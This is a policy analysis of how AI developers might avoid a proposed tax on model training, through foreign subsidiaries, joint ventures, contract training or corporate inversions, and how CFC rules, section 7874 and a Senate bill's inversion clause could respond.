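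Martin and colleagues found that the European Union gave away many more permits than it needed to. They interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries, and in no industry did the average firm expect to close completely and move outside Europe. The firms varied a lot, though, and a government can't see what moving would cost any one of them. A firm that wants free permits therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how likely it is to leave. A frontier developer asking for a lower tax rate would have the same incentive.

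Cement works and steel mills are expensive to abandon, so evidence from their managers may not be a good guide to the behavior of developers that rent their computing and can send a finished model over a network.

### Renting and owning

Judging by the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would be unusually cheap to leave. Anthropic would owe roughly $3.75 billion over the 90-day notice period at the full monthly fee, but it would still get three months of computing for that money, so most of it would not be a cost of moving. Anthropic's main difficulty would be finding as much capacity abroad.

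A developer that owns its data centers has more to lose by moving training abroad than one that rents them. Suppose the data centers that do the $5 billion of home training are worth $15 billion to the developer but only $9 billion to anybody else. If the developer sold them to move abroad, it would lose $6 billion, which is more than the $5 billion it would save in territorial tax. A renter that could leave at short notice would avoid this loss and might move.

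Many rental contracts are much less flexible. Forlini reports that Anthropic's large computing deals last between one and 20 years, and that the leases for Anthropic Direct commit it to $125.2 billion of rent over five years. If the hypothetical developer had rented all its home capacity on five-year leases that it could neither cancel nor pass on, it would probably wait for them to end. The move would still save $0.5 billion a year, but the delay would reduce the value of that saving today from $5 billion to $3.1 billion, and the government would collect five more years of tax.

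Companies can change how they use a data center more quickly than they can sell it. INFRAS, a Swiss consultancy, distinguishes two kinds of relocation in its study of how carbon prices affect AI data centers. In the short term, operators can shift work between existing sites, and over a longer period they can build new sites in cheaper places. Under a tax on training, a developer with data centers in several countries could train on its foreign machines and use its home ones to answer customers' questions. It could do this without moving any machines or selling anything at a loss.

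The computing a developer already uses abroad to serve customers limits how much training it could move this way. Downing puts the customers' share of Anthropic's computing bill at less than a third. A developer with the same mix and $10 billion of training would spend less than $5 billion on serving customers, so it couldn't move $5 billion of training by swapping alone, even if it served every customer from abroad. It would need some new foreign capacity, which it could rent or build as it grew. Owning data centers at home therefore slows the move of training abroad, but it doesn't affect where the developer puts its next data center.

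Ownership is much less of an obstacle when only the company moves. The original resident company can keep its data centers and rent them to its new foreign parent, which contracts for the training. Under a residence base, this brings the bill to zero. Under a combined base, training in the home country is still taxable, but the two related companies set the price of the computing themselves. If the subsidiary charged $3 billion for computing worth $6 billion, the tax would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.3 billion. To prevent this, the law would have to use a market price, count operations instead of dollars, or set a minimum based on the data center's costs, as Wyden's staff propose for operators that use their own machines.

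## Can a developer escape by training through a foreign subsidiary?

A developer could set up a subsidiary in Norway and have it sign all the computing contracts. Under a simple residence-based tax, the developer's bill would fall to zero, as it did in the earlier example when a new foreign parent signed them. The developer would still own the subsidiary, choose what it trained and use the models.

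Companies used to do much the same with profits. A parent could put money into a subsidiary in a low-tax country, let the subsidiary lend it out, and owe nothing at home on the interest until the subsidiary paid a dividend. Governments responded with rules for controlled foreign corporations (CFCs), which are foreign companies that residents of the taxing country control. CFC rules tax the resident owners on some or all of the company's income, even if it has paid no dividend. The United States adopted the first CFC rules in 1962. By 2020, 64 countries had them, twice as many as in 2001, according to *Design and Consequences of CFC and GILTI Rules* (Overesch, Schindler and Wamser, 2024). A government that wanted to tax training in foreign subsidiaries could therefore start from definitions its tax authority probably already uses.

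### How the American rules work

The 1962 law is known as Subpart F after its place in the tax code. Section 951, *Amounts included in gross income of United States shareholders*, defines a "United States shareholder" as an American person or company with at least 10% of a foreign company's votes or of the value of its shares. Under Section 957 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, a foreign company is a CFC if its United States shareholders together own more than half of its votes or of its value on any day of the year.

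If two American companies each own 30% of a Norwegian company, it is a CFC, because together they hold 60%. If eleven unrelated American investors own 9% each, Americans hold 99% of the company, but it is not a CFC, because each investor owns less than 10%.

Large groups often hold foreign companies through other foreign companies. Suppose an American parent owns 60% of an Irish company, which owns 60% of a Norwegian one. The parent's share of the Norwegian company is only 36%. But for the control test, the code treats a company with more than half of the votes as having all of them. The Irish company therefore counts as owning all of the Norwegian company's voting shares, the parent counts as owning 60% of those, and the Norwegian company is a CFC. The parent still pays tax on only 36% of the Norwegian company's income, because the taxable amount is based on actual ownership. Under rules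 like these, a developer can't escape by adding layers of companies, but it can reduce its bill by bringing in real outside investors.

Subpart F applies mainly to income that a group can easily move between countries, such as interest, and taxes it at the full corporate rate (Congressional Research Service, *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, 2025). Each United States shareholder adds its share of that income to its own. An American company that owns 80% of a CFC with $100 million of interest adds $80 million and owes $16.8 million at the 21% rate, before any credit for foreign tax. It owes this even if the CFC has paid no dividend. The Supreme Court upheld a similar one-time tax on owners in *Moore v. United States* (2024).

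### The minimum tax on foreign profits

Subpart F left out most profits from ordinary business, such as renting computers to unrelated customers. Until 2017, the United States taxed those profits only when a subsidiary paid them to its American owner as dividends. Congress then exempted those dividends and introduced a yearly minimum tax on "global intangible low-taxed income," or GILTI. Without having to identify any intangible property, an American company added up its CFCs' profits, subtracted 10% of the value of their tangible business assets, and paid 10.5% on the rest.

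Under this formula, a parent company could owe little American tax on the profit from a foreign data center. Suppose a foreign subsidiary had $10 billion of buildings and chips, made $1.2 billion of profit and paid no foreign tax. The parent could subtract $1 billion from that profit, so it owed 10.5% of the remaining $200 million, or $21 million. *How Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Change US International Taxation?* (Brosy 2026) points out that a company could lower its American tax by holding more tangible assets abroad, which amounted to a subsidy for offshore investment.

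The 2025 tax act ended that deduction and raised the rate to 12.6% for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025. It also renamed the taxable amount net CFC tested income. The parent in the example now owes about $151 million. Companies can credit 90% of the foreign tax on these profits, up from 80%, so a foreign rate of 14% is generally enough to eliminate the US tax. They still calculate the tax on all their CFCs together, so high taxes in one country can reduce the US tax on profits from another.

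A developer therefore has a somewhat weaker tax reason to build data centers abroad than it had in 2025. But a tax on profit is a poor substitute for a tax on training, because training is a cost. If the Norwegian subsidiary spends $4 billion training a model for its parent and charges $4.4 billion, its profit is $400 million, and the American tax on that profit is at most about $50 million. A 10% tax on the training spending would be $400 million.

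The subsidiary may make a loss if it keeps the model and hasn't started selling it. Under the U.S. Code's *Net CFC tested income included in gross income of United States shareholders*, an owner subtracts its share of its CFCs' losses from its share of their profits. An expensive training run could therefore reduce the tax the parent owes on its other foreign subsidiaries' profits.

### A CFC rule for training

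A government could keep the ownership tests and apply them to training instead of income. In plain words, the rule might be:

- A foreign company is controlled if resident owners, each with at least 10% of its votes or value, together hold more than half of either.
- Each of those owners owes tax on its share of the company's training, as if it had done that part of the training itself.
- Shares that an owner holds through other companies count, and so do shares it has an option to buy when the tax authority decides who controls the company.
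- If the tax applies only above some amount of compute, the authority compares that amount with the whole training run, including any parts that related companies carried out.

The last clause prevents some easy avoidance. Suppose the tax starts at 10²⁵ operations and a CFC trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵. A parent that owns 60% of the CFC has a portion of 0.9 × 10²⁵, which would be below the threshold if the authority counted only that portion. Four subsidiaries could also each carry out a quarter of a run, passing the unfinished model from one to the next, and none would reach the threshold alone.

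An American tax with this rule would also avoid much of the difficulty with DeepMind. Alphabet would owe the tax whether DeepMind Technologies Limited or another wholly owned subsidiary did the training, so the government would not have to decide which of them trained the model. The rule would help Britain much less, because it assigns a subsidiary's training to a resident owner, and DeepMind's ultimate owner is American. Britain could not use it to tax DeepMind on training by Alphabet's other subsidiaries.

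### Joint ventures, options and contracts

Suppose a developer owns all of a foreign company that does $4 billion of training a year. The draft rule works as intended in this case, and the developer owes the 10% tax on the full amount, which is $400 million.

A 50/50 joint venture with a Norwegian partner escapes the tax, because the developer does not hold more than half of it. If the partner were another resident developer, the two would together hold 100% and owe $200 million each. The value test catches some ventures that are equal only on paper. For example, a developer with half of the votes controls the company if its shares carry 60% of the value. But the developer could instead take its extra reward as license fees or loan interest, which would not change the value of its shares much.

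Lowering the threshold to exactly half would achieve little, since the partners could agree on 49% and 51%. Congress has already set a lower threshold, 25%, for certain foreign insurance companies under section 957. A government could also treat a foreign company as controlled if the developer includes it in its consolidated accounts. Pillar Two, the 15% international minimum tax, mostly uses this test to define a group. Accounting rules sometimes require a company to consolidate a business without holding a majority of its votes, if it directs the main activities and takes much of the gain or loss. But in a true joint venture neither partner can act alone, so often neither consolidates it, and a lower ownership threshold would still be necessary.

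The argument against a low ownership threshold is that a minority owner may be unable to stop a training run or even find out how large it was. This is a serious objection for an investor with 10%, but a much weaker one for a frontier developer with 49%, which can make receiving figures on the size of training runs a condition of investing.

The draft rule treats a company as controlled if the developer owns 49% of it and has an option to buy the other 51%. Section 318 of the US tax code treats options the same way. But an American owner pays tax only on the shares it owns, so a training tax that worked the same way would charge the developer for 49% of the run, or $196 million. The developer could exercise the option after the model was finished and get the other 51% of the training untaxed. The government could prevent this by including the option shares in the charge, or by billing the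 developer for the rest of the run when it exercises the option.

Ownership tests don't work if a developer hires an independent foreign company to train a model and license it back, because the developer owns none of that company. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is different because Anthropic rents the machines and does the training itself.

To tax contract training, the law has to treat the customer as the trainer. American law already does something similar for the research tax credit. A company can claim the credit for a contractor's research if the company agreed to the work in advance, has a right to use the results, and must pay even if the research fails. A developer that sends its methods and data to Norway, pays $4 billion in installments and receives the model would meet those conditions. A business that buys access to a model already on the market would not, and it shouldn't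 owe a training tax.

Suppose, though, that the developer promises to pay $5 billion for a license only if the model passes certain tests, and the Norwegian company borrows against that promise to fund the run. The developer doesn't have to pay if the model fails, so the research credit's conditions would not apply, even though the run would not have happened without the developer. A training tax would need a broader condition, such as one met by any advance commitment that covers most of the cost of a run.

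In contract training, the outside company would want a high price for taking the risk of failure, and the developer would have to trust it with methods that are among the developer's most valuable secrets. With $400 million at stake on each $4 billion of training, some developers might accept those drawbacks, especially if the outside company's founders were former colleagues.

| Who does $4 billion of training abroad | Tax under the draft rule | Tax with a 25% threshold, full charge for options and a contract rule |
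|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | $400 million | $400 million |
| 50/50 venture with a foreign partner | $0 | $200 million |
| 49% stake with an option on the rest | $196 million | $400 million |
| Independent company training to order | $0 | $400 million |

A developer that already has a foreign parent could also deliberately give up control of a subsidiary. It might sell 60% of its Norwegian company to the parent and keep 40%. Congress dealt with this in 2017 by treating the American company as the owner of shares its foreign parent held, but the change also turned many unrelated foreign companies into CFCs. In 2025 Congress replaced it with the narrower section 951B, which The Tax Adviser's *The new CFC tax landscape after OBBBA* describes. The American company still has to include its own share of the foreign company's income. A training tax with the same provision would collect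 $160 million in this example, and the foreign parent's 60% share would go untaxed.

### The outbound investment rule

The United States already has one rule that combines foreign subsidiaries with compute thresholds. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), usually called the outbound investment rule, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. It bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, the Treasury set the notification threshold at 10²³ operations, according to LexBlog. The rule generally bans investment in companies developing models above 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Sanders uses in his bill.

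An American investor can't avoid the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* by having a foreign subsidiary make the deal. The rule requires notification of certain transactions by an American "or its controlled foreign entity". Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations* explains that a parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop its subsidiary from making a deal that would be illegal for the parent. To judge whether the parent has done enough, the Treasury considers things like compliance agreements with the subsidiary and whether the parent used its rights as a shareholder.

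The duty therefore falls on the American parent, which the government can punish, and the Treasury doesn't need authority over the subsidiary. A training tax could work the same way. The parent would have to report its subsidiaries' training and would owe the tax if it failed to obtain the figures.

The resemblance is limited because the compute threshold applies to the Chinese company's model, not to anything the American group trains. An investor also needs to know only whether a model is above the threshold, whereas a parent calculating a tax would need the amount or cost of every run, and the tax authority would need a way to check it. The Treasury did have to decide what counts as developing a model, and it exempted companies that adapt somebody else's model purely for their own internal, noncommercial use. A training tax would need a similar boundary.

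The program began with a 2023 executive order, which a later president could have revoked, but Congress has since written it into law. It did so through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the defense act of December 18, 2025. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that the act made no immediate change to the Treasury's regulations but requires new ones by March 2027. The new regulations will extend the program to more technologies and to other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The 2024 regulations apply until the new ones take effect.

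### How companies respond to CFC rules

*Taxing multinationals beyond borders* (Clifford, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on how companies react. It studies multinational groups from 57 home countries between 2003 and 2013. Of those countries, 22 had CFC rules for at least part of the period. Most of the rules applied only to subsidiaries in countries with tax rates below a set limit, which in Germany was 25%. In 2012 Finland cut its corporate tax rate to 24.5%, which brought the Finnish subsidiaries of German groups under Germany's rules. Britain's limit was lower, so its rules still didn't apply to the Finnish subsidiaries of British groups.

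Clifford used many such reforms to compare subsidiaries in the same country whose parents were in different countries. A recession in Finland, for instance, would affect German-owned and British-owned subsidiaries there alike, so it could not explain a difference between them. When a subsidiary came under CFC rules, its financial profit, mostly interest and similar income, fell by about 14%.

The estimate was about 13% in the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2019. According to Overesch and colleagues, that version found that financial profit rose by 4.4% in the same groups' home-country companies and by 5.2% in their other foreign companies. Clifford concluded that roughly half of the extra tax revenue went to the country enforcing the rules, but that result is less certain than the fall in profit. Hansen, Merlo and Wamser (2023), also reviewed by Overesch and colleagues,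 found that groups moved profits to other foreign subsidiaries just outside the rules rather than to the parent.

Groups also changed where they set up new subsidiaries. Clifford found that a group under CFC rules was 0.4 percentage points more likely to choose a given country just above the tax limit than one just below it. This difference is large because the average chance of choosing any particular country was only 1.5%.

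A training tax would give developers no reason to look for a country with a tax rate just above a threshold, because the home government would charge the same rate on a subsidiary's training everywhere. The important threshold would be the ownership share that counts as control. If companies rearrange their loans and subsidiaries to stay just outside CFC rules, developers would presumably rearrange their shareholdings too, and a government with a 50% threshold should expect many stakes of 49% or 50%.

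Financial profit is also much easier to move than training, since a group can often shift interest by rewriting a loan. Egger and Wamser (2015) studied the buildings and equipment of German companies' foreign subsidiaries, which are more comparable to data centers. Germany's CFC rules reduced these fixed assets by about €7 million per subsidiary, or 64%, according to the summary by Overesch and colleagues. The estimate applies to subsidiaries close to the limits in the German rules, so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a $10 billion data center. But it suggests that CFC rules can affect physical investment as well as bookkeeping.

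When a country adopts controlled foreign corporation (CFC) rules, some of the effects appear in other countries. Bunn's *Ripple Effects from Controlled Foreign Corporation Rules* cites a study by James Albertus of foreign companies' subsidiaries in the United States. These subsidiaries reduced investment by 12% and employment by 16% when their parent companies' home countries adopted CFC rules.

The United States accidentally undid its own CFC rules in 1997, when the Treasury tried to simplify tax returns by letting companies tick a box to treat certain foreign subsidiaries as branches. An American group could then have its German subsidiary borrow from a tax-haven company that the subsidiary owned. Germany treated them as separate companies and allowed a deduction for the interest. For American tax purposes the haven company was a branch of the German one, so there was no loan and no interest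 income for Subpart F to tax. Overesch, Strueder and Wamser (2020) found that American multinationals' effective tax rates fell by four to six percentage points compared with those of similar European companies. Developers could avoid a training tax in the same way if they could choose which of their companies the law recognizes.

### The European limit

European Union countries have less freedom to tax a parent company on what its subsidiary does. Cadbury Schweppes, a British maker of chocolate and soft drinks, had an Irish subsidiary that handled the group's finances and paid tax at a low rate. Britain, then a member of the EU, tried to tax the parent on the subsidiary's profits. The company argued that this violated its freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in any member state.

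The European Court of Justice (2006) ruled that a country can apply such rules only to "wholly artificial arrangements" intended to escape its tax. If the subsidiary is really established and carries on "genuine economic activities" in the other country, the parent's country can't tax its profits in this way, even if the group chose the location for tax reasons. The ruling also protects subsidiaries in Norway, which belongs to the European Economic Area but not the EU. It doesn't bind the United States or protect a French company's subsidiary in Texas or Brazil.

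Companies made use of the ruling. *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) compared multinationals from the eleven EU countries that had to relax their CFC rules with multinationals from EU countries that had none. The share of new subsidiaries that the affected multinationals placed in low-tax countries rose by 28%, with no corresponding change in high-tax countries.

They also studied a 2016 EU directive that required every member state to adopt CFC rules with an exemption for real activity. Groups newly subject to such rules spent more on staff in their low-tax subsidiaries but did not invest more in buildings and equipment there. These groups also spent less on staff in their high-tax subsidiaries, so they had apparently moved activity, or at least the reporting of it, from one country to another.

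A French training tax would face this limit if it borrowed the CFC approach. A French developer might set up a Luxembourg company with no staff or equipment and have it rent machines in France or Sweden. France could probably treat that company as artificial and tax the parent for its training. But if the developer's Swedish subsidiary ran a data center with its own chips, engineers and power supply, France would find it hard to argue that the subsidiary was artificial.

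France would have a good argument that its tax differs from the British rules. Those rules applied only to low-taxed foreign subsidiaries, so a group could be worse off for having set up abroad. A French group that owed the same 10% on training in France and in Sweden would not be worse off for training in Sweden, unless Sweden taxed the training as well. The European court has never considered a tax of this kind. If it rejected the argument, a French developer could escape a French residence tax by training in its own Swedish data center, while an American developer with the same data center would still owe an American residence tax.

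## Can the parent company change its residence?

CFC rules work only if there is a resident owner to tax, so a developer could avoid them by putting a foreign company at the top of the group. An American corporation would do this through an inversion, and Congress and the Treasury have spent more than twenty years making inversions harder.

### How an inversion works

Suppose a Delaware developer forms a new company in Bermuda. The Bermuda company acquires the developer and gives the developer's shareholders one Bermuda share for each Delaware share. The shareholders own the same business as before, but its parent is now foreign. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calls this a pure inversion. According to CBO's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), the first American company to invert was McDermott International, an engineering and construction company. It moved its tax residence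 from Texas to Panama in 1983 but kept its headquarters in Houston.

The new parent then takes over as much of the group's foreign business as it can and often lends money to the old American company, which deducts the interest from its American profits. CBO studied companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and were profitable both before and after. Their worldwide tax fell from an average of 29% of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18% in the year after, although some companies' rates rose.

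### Section 7874

Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, and applied it to deals completed after March 4, 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, a deal counts as an inversion if it meets three conditions:

- A foreign company acquires substantially all of an American corporation's property, directly or by acquiring its shares.
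- The American corporation's former shareholders receive at least 60% of the foreign company, by votes or value, in return for their old shares.
- The combined group does not have substantial business activities in the foreign company's home country.

If the former shareholders hold 80% or more of the foreign parent, it is treated as an American company for all federal tax purposes, regardless of any tax treaty. If they hold between 60% and 80%, the parent is treated as foreign, but the old American company faces a special tax on certain gains for ten years. Section 7874 does not apply if they hold less than 60%.

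In a merger where everybody is paid in shares, the calculation is:

Former owners' share = value of the American company ÷ value of the two companies together

If an American developer worth a hypothetical $600 billion merges with a foreign company worth $100 billion under a new foreign parent, the developer's former owners hold 86% of the new parent ($600 billion ÷ $700 billion). The parent is then American for tax purposes, and a residence-based training tax in the tax code would still apply to it. If the foreign company is worth $450 billion, the former owners hold 57%, and the new parent is foreign for tax purposes. It could then sign the computing contracts and owe no residence tax.

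| Value of the foreign partner | Former owners' share | Result under section 7874 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a new shell company) | 100% | New parent is American |
| $100 billion | 86% | New parent is American |
| $200 billion | 75% | New parent is foreign, with a ten-year tax on gains |
| $450 billion | 57% | New parent is foreign, with no penalty |

To bring its shareholders' stake in the merged company below 80%, a company needs a partner worth more than a quarter of its own value. Getting below 60% requires a partner worth more than two-thirds of its value. For this developer, those amounts are $150 billion and $400 billion. Few foreign companies are that large, and fewer would want to merge with an AI developer, so a high valuation makes it harder to leave.

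A frontier developer couldn't get around this by selling new shares to the public, even if it was going public anyway. If it inverted into a shell and the shell sold $200 billion of new shares, the former owners would hold only 75%. But the U.S. Code doesn't count shares sold in a public offering related to the deal, so the former owners would still be counted as holding 100%.

The exception for real business abroad is narrow. The Treasury requires the group to have at least 25% of its employees, pay, tangible assets and income in the new home country. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) explains that the threshold was 10% before 2012, and that the insurance broker Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan used the exception to move to Britain. A developer with a quarter of its data centers in Norway might meet the condition on assets. But it would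 also need a quarter of its employees and payroll there, and because a data center mostly needs technicians and guards, the developer would have to move a large part of its research staff.

### Merging with a smaller company

Section 7874 largely ended pure inversions into tax havens. Companies that still wanted a foreign parent looked for a real foreign business to merge with, preferably a much smaller one so that they kept control. In 2012 Eaton, an American maker of industrial equipment, announced a merger with Cooper, an Irish company that had itself left the United States before the 2004 law. Eaton's shareholders expected to own 73% of the new Irish parent, and Eaton's chief executive would run it. The company expected $165 million of tax benefits in 2016, out of $535 million in total savings. Eaton went ahead with the merger even though its shareholders' 73% stake exposed it to the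 ten-year tax on gains.

Companies also found ways to change the ownership calculation. If the $600 billion developer merged with a company worth $140 billion, its shareholders would hold 81% of the combined company. The developer could pay them a special dividend of $60 billion before the merger, which would reduce its value to $540 billion and their share to 79%. It could also look for a partner whose value came mostly from cash.

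The Treasury dealt with both methods in September 2014, when it said it would add back unusually large dividends and ignore a partner's cash and other passive assets if they made up more than half of its value. It also made it harder for inverted companies to use past foreign profits without paying American tax. Ten companies with about $300 billion of assets had announced inversions earlier that year, and CBO found that only four completed them. The new rules were only part of the reason. The drugstore chain Walgreens had decided in August to stay American after public criticism, and Pfizer's attempt to buy the British drug maker AstraZeneca failed because the two companies couldn't agree.

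In 2015 the Treasury tightened its rule against inflating a foreign merger partner by clarifying that the rule covered business assets as well as cash. That would matter if, for example, a foreign government offered to give a small company data centers and power plants so that an American developer could merge with it. The Treasury also stopped companies from merging with a partner in one country and putting the new parent in another with lower taxes.

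### Why Pfizer and Allergan called off their deal

In November 2015 Pfizer announced a merger with Allergan, an Irish drug company. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold. Allergan was big enough to keep their share that low, but it owed much of its size to American companies it had recently bought with its own shares.

On April 4, 2016, the Treasury announced that it would ignore the part of a foreign partner's value that came from American companies it had acquired with shares in the previous three years. Marples and Gravelle cite an estimate from Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, that this raised Pfizer's share from 56% to roughly 70%. That estimate implies the rule removed about 20 of the 44 percentage points belonging to Allergan's owners, since 56 ÷ (56 + 24) is 70%.

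At 70%, the new parent would still have been foreign, but Pfizer would have faced the restrictions on inverted companies, including the 2014 limits on using old foreign profits. Pfizer had $73 billion of earnings abroad in 2012. It withdrew from the merger two days after the announcement.

The Treasury stopped Pfizer's inversion, the largest ever proposed, by making it less profitable, without treating the new parent as American. This is a weaker precedent for a training tax than it looks, because a developer whose former owners held 70% of a new foreign parent would, like Pfizer, lose some income tax benefits, but the parent could still sign computing contracts without owing residence tax on the training. Unless Congress changed the law, only the 80% test would fully protect a residence-based training tax.

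The Treasury also had to defend its rules in court. *Corporate Inversions* (Davis and Denault, 2017) describes a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby. In September 2017, a federal judge in Texas set aside the rule on previous acquisitions because the Treasury had issued it without first asking for public comment. The Treasury issued substantially the same rule as a final regulation in July 2018, according to *Final Regulations on Inversions* (Shearman & Sterling, 2018).

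### How many companies left?

CBO counted 60 inversions between 1983 and 2015, excluding companies that moved after a bankruptcy or a private equity takeover. Including those companies would have brought the total to 73.

| Period | Completed inversions |
|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 1 |
| 1994–2013 | 48 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | At least 6 |

Inversions first became common between 1999 and 2002. They slowed in 2003, when companies expected Congress to pass a retroactive law. They stopped briefly after the 2004 act and started again in 2005. So the act changed how companies inverted more than how many did, at least over the following decade.

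Inversions more or less disappeared after the 2017 tax act, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. *A Competitive U.S. Tax System Supports Business Investment in America*, a 2025 newsletter supporting the act, counts 27 major tax-related inversions in the five years before it and none afterwards. The act's supporters credit it with the change. *Recalling Inversions*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favors lower business taxes, also reports no major inversion after the act and warns that raising taxes again could bring them back.

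The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Marples and Gravelle report that acquisitions of American businesses from Ireland, a favorite destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. President Trump signed the tax act on December 22, 2017, so nearly all of the fall came before the lower rate. Anticipation of a tax cut can't easily explain the 80% fall in 2016, because most of that year had passed before the November election made a large cut likely. Companies may have been waiting for the cut in 2017, when Pfizer's chief executive said that big deals were on hold until Congress decided on tax reform.

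The act also included new penalties for inversions, so a simple comparison of the years before and after it can't separate their effect from that of the lower rate. A company that inverts within ten years of the act owes 35% on the foreign profits it had built up by 2017, instead of the 8% or 15.5% that other companies paid. This is a serious threat to old multinationals, but it doesn't affect a developer founded in 2021, which had no profits by 2017. It expires in December 2027.

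The act may not even have reduced the American tax on foreign profits, the main tax companies inverted to avoid. *The Consequences of the 2017 US International Tax Reform* (Dharmapala, 2023) suggests that the new minimum tax may cost many American multinationals more than the old tax on dividends from their subsidiaries. Investors seem to have agreed, because shares in multinationals did worse than shares in purely domestic companies while Congress was passing the act.

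Some evidence also suggests that the tax cut discouraged inversions. American companies spent 50% more on foreign acquisitions in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before, according to PwC data published in Tax Notes (2020), and foreign purchases of American companies fell. But the studies in Dharmapala's survey found that American multinationals became less likely to make cross-border acquisitions. The most reasonable conclusion is that the Treasury's rules stopped most inversions by 2016, and that the lower rate has helped keep the number down since.

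*Inverting the Tax Landscape* (Herzfeld 2026) describes companies recently moving their residence to the United States. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told the IRS in June that the 2017 tax act and strong American capital markets had persuaded a number of foreign companies to become American (Bloomberg Tax, *Firm Tells IRS to Scrap ‘Outdated’ Inbound Transactions Rules*, 2026). A large training tax on resident companies would give AI developers a reason not to do the same. Dharmapala cites a study of headquarters moves between 1997 and 2007, which found that raising the tax on foreign profits by 10 percentage points increased relocations by a third.

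Wamhoff (2019), in *Legislation to Block Corporate Inversions Is Still Needed*, argues that the 2017 tax act did not solve the problem of inversions. If he is right, the United States has been relying partly on low taxes to keep companies from leaving, and if it added a residence-based training tax, it would have to rely on anti-inversion rules alone.

### The clause in Sanders's bill

Sanders would make those rules stricter for AI companies. The U.S. Senate text of S. 4825, his bill to take half the shares of large AI companies, keeps the 80% test for every industry and adds the idea of an "inverted applicable AI company". A foreign company becomes American for tax purposes if it acquires substantially all the property of an American AI company covered by the bill and meets either of these tests:

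- The AI company's former owners hold more than 50% of the foreign company, by votes or value, because of their old shares.
- The combined group's management is mainly in the United States, and at least 25% of its employees, pay, assets or income is there.

The 57% merger in the earlier example would no longer work. To pass the ownership test, the $600 billion developer would need a partner worth at least as much as itself. With a $700 billion partner, its former owners would hold 46% of the combined group. But the new parent would still be American under the management test if the executives kept running the group from San Francisco and a quarter of its payroll was in the United States. Payroll is one of the test's four measures, and the group would only have to meet one of them.

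The bill keeps the exception for companies with substantial business in the parent's home country. To qualify, a group must reach the 25% threshold on every measure. The Treasury could raise that threshold and lower the one for activity in the United States, but it couldn't change either to make the rules easier to avoid.

A developer might avoid the management test by moving some executives abroad. The bill requires the Treasury to treat management as American if "substantially all" of the senior people who make the group's daily decisions work in the United States. If a developer has ten such executives and moves three to London, the remaining seven might not count as "substantially all," and the automatic rule might not apply. The Treasury could write a broader rule, since the bill lets it decide which other cases count, but the developer could contest its treatment in court.

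Most of this clause comes from an older proposal for all industries. Sanders and nine other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2026* (2026) four months before his AI bill. EY (2026) reports that Representative Lloyd Doggett joined the senators in reintroducing it, and his House version has the same two tests. President Obama's budgets proposed a 50% threshold as early as 2014, and President Biden proposed it again in 2021, but Congress has never passed it.

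| | Current law | Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2026 | S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | All | All | Stricter tests for AI only |
| Former owners' share that makes the parent American | 80% or more | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Separate test for American management and activity | No | Yes, with a 25% threshold | Yes, with a 25% threshold |
| Deals covered | After March 4, 2003 | After May 8, 2014 | No date given for the AI tests |

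Doggett's older bill would apply to deals completed after May 8, 2014, according to congress.wiki's summary, so a company would gain nothing by rushing to finish an inversion before Congress voted. Sanders's clause takes effect 90 days after the bill becomes law, and it is unclear whether it covers earlier deals. A developer that completed a merger during those 90 days could argue that no "applicable AI company" existed under the law when the deal closed. Congress could remove that argument by applying the tests from the day the bill was introduced.

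A developer could also leave before its AI revenue passed $200 million a year, because Sanders's tests apply only to deals involving a company already covered by the bill. The ordinary 80% test would still stop a pure inversion. But a small developer could merge with a foreign company half its size, leaving its former owners with 67% of the combined company, and then grow under a foreign parent. A training tax should use a test based on compute, or apply the 50% threshold to every company.

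### Selling the model or moving the team

The current inversion rule and Sanders's clause both apply only if the foreign company acquires "substantially all" of the American company's property, and neither gives a percentage. For certain tax-free mergers, the IRS has traditionally accepted 90% of a company's net assets and 70% of its gross assets as enough, but that guideline wasn't written for inversions. A developer might try to avoid both rules by selling only part of its business.

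Suppose the $600 billion developer sells its newest model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to a foreign company for $200 billion. The weights are a third of the developer's value, clearly not substantially all of it. The developer keeps its brand, customers and data centers. The foreign company does all further training from those weights and licenses the resulting models to the American developer to sell. Within a couple of years, the American developer might no longer train any models.

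Whether moving the weights to a foreign company works depends partly on how the shareholders come to own that company. If the developer puts the weights into a foreign subsidiary and hands out the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, the Treasury's 2014 rules treat the subsidiary as American. Companies used such spin-offs, sometimes called "spinversions", before those rules. If the same investors instead start a foreign company with fresh cash and it buys the weights, they own it because they paid for new shares. Both ownership tests count only shares that people receive because they held the old ones, so the former owners' share under the tests would be zero.

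The law has some protection against arrangements like this. The U.S. Code disregards transfers of property that are part of a plan whose main purposes include avoiding section 7874. It also covers purchases made over a four-year period, so a company can't escape by selling a quarter of its property each year. But someone has to prove that the plan had that purpose, and the investors would probably say they wanted cheap Norwegian electricity. The four-year rule wouldn't help either if the American company kept a large and profitable business.

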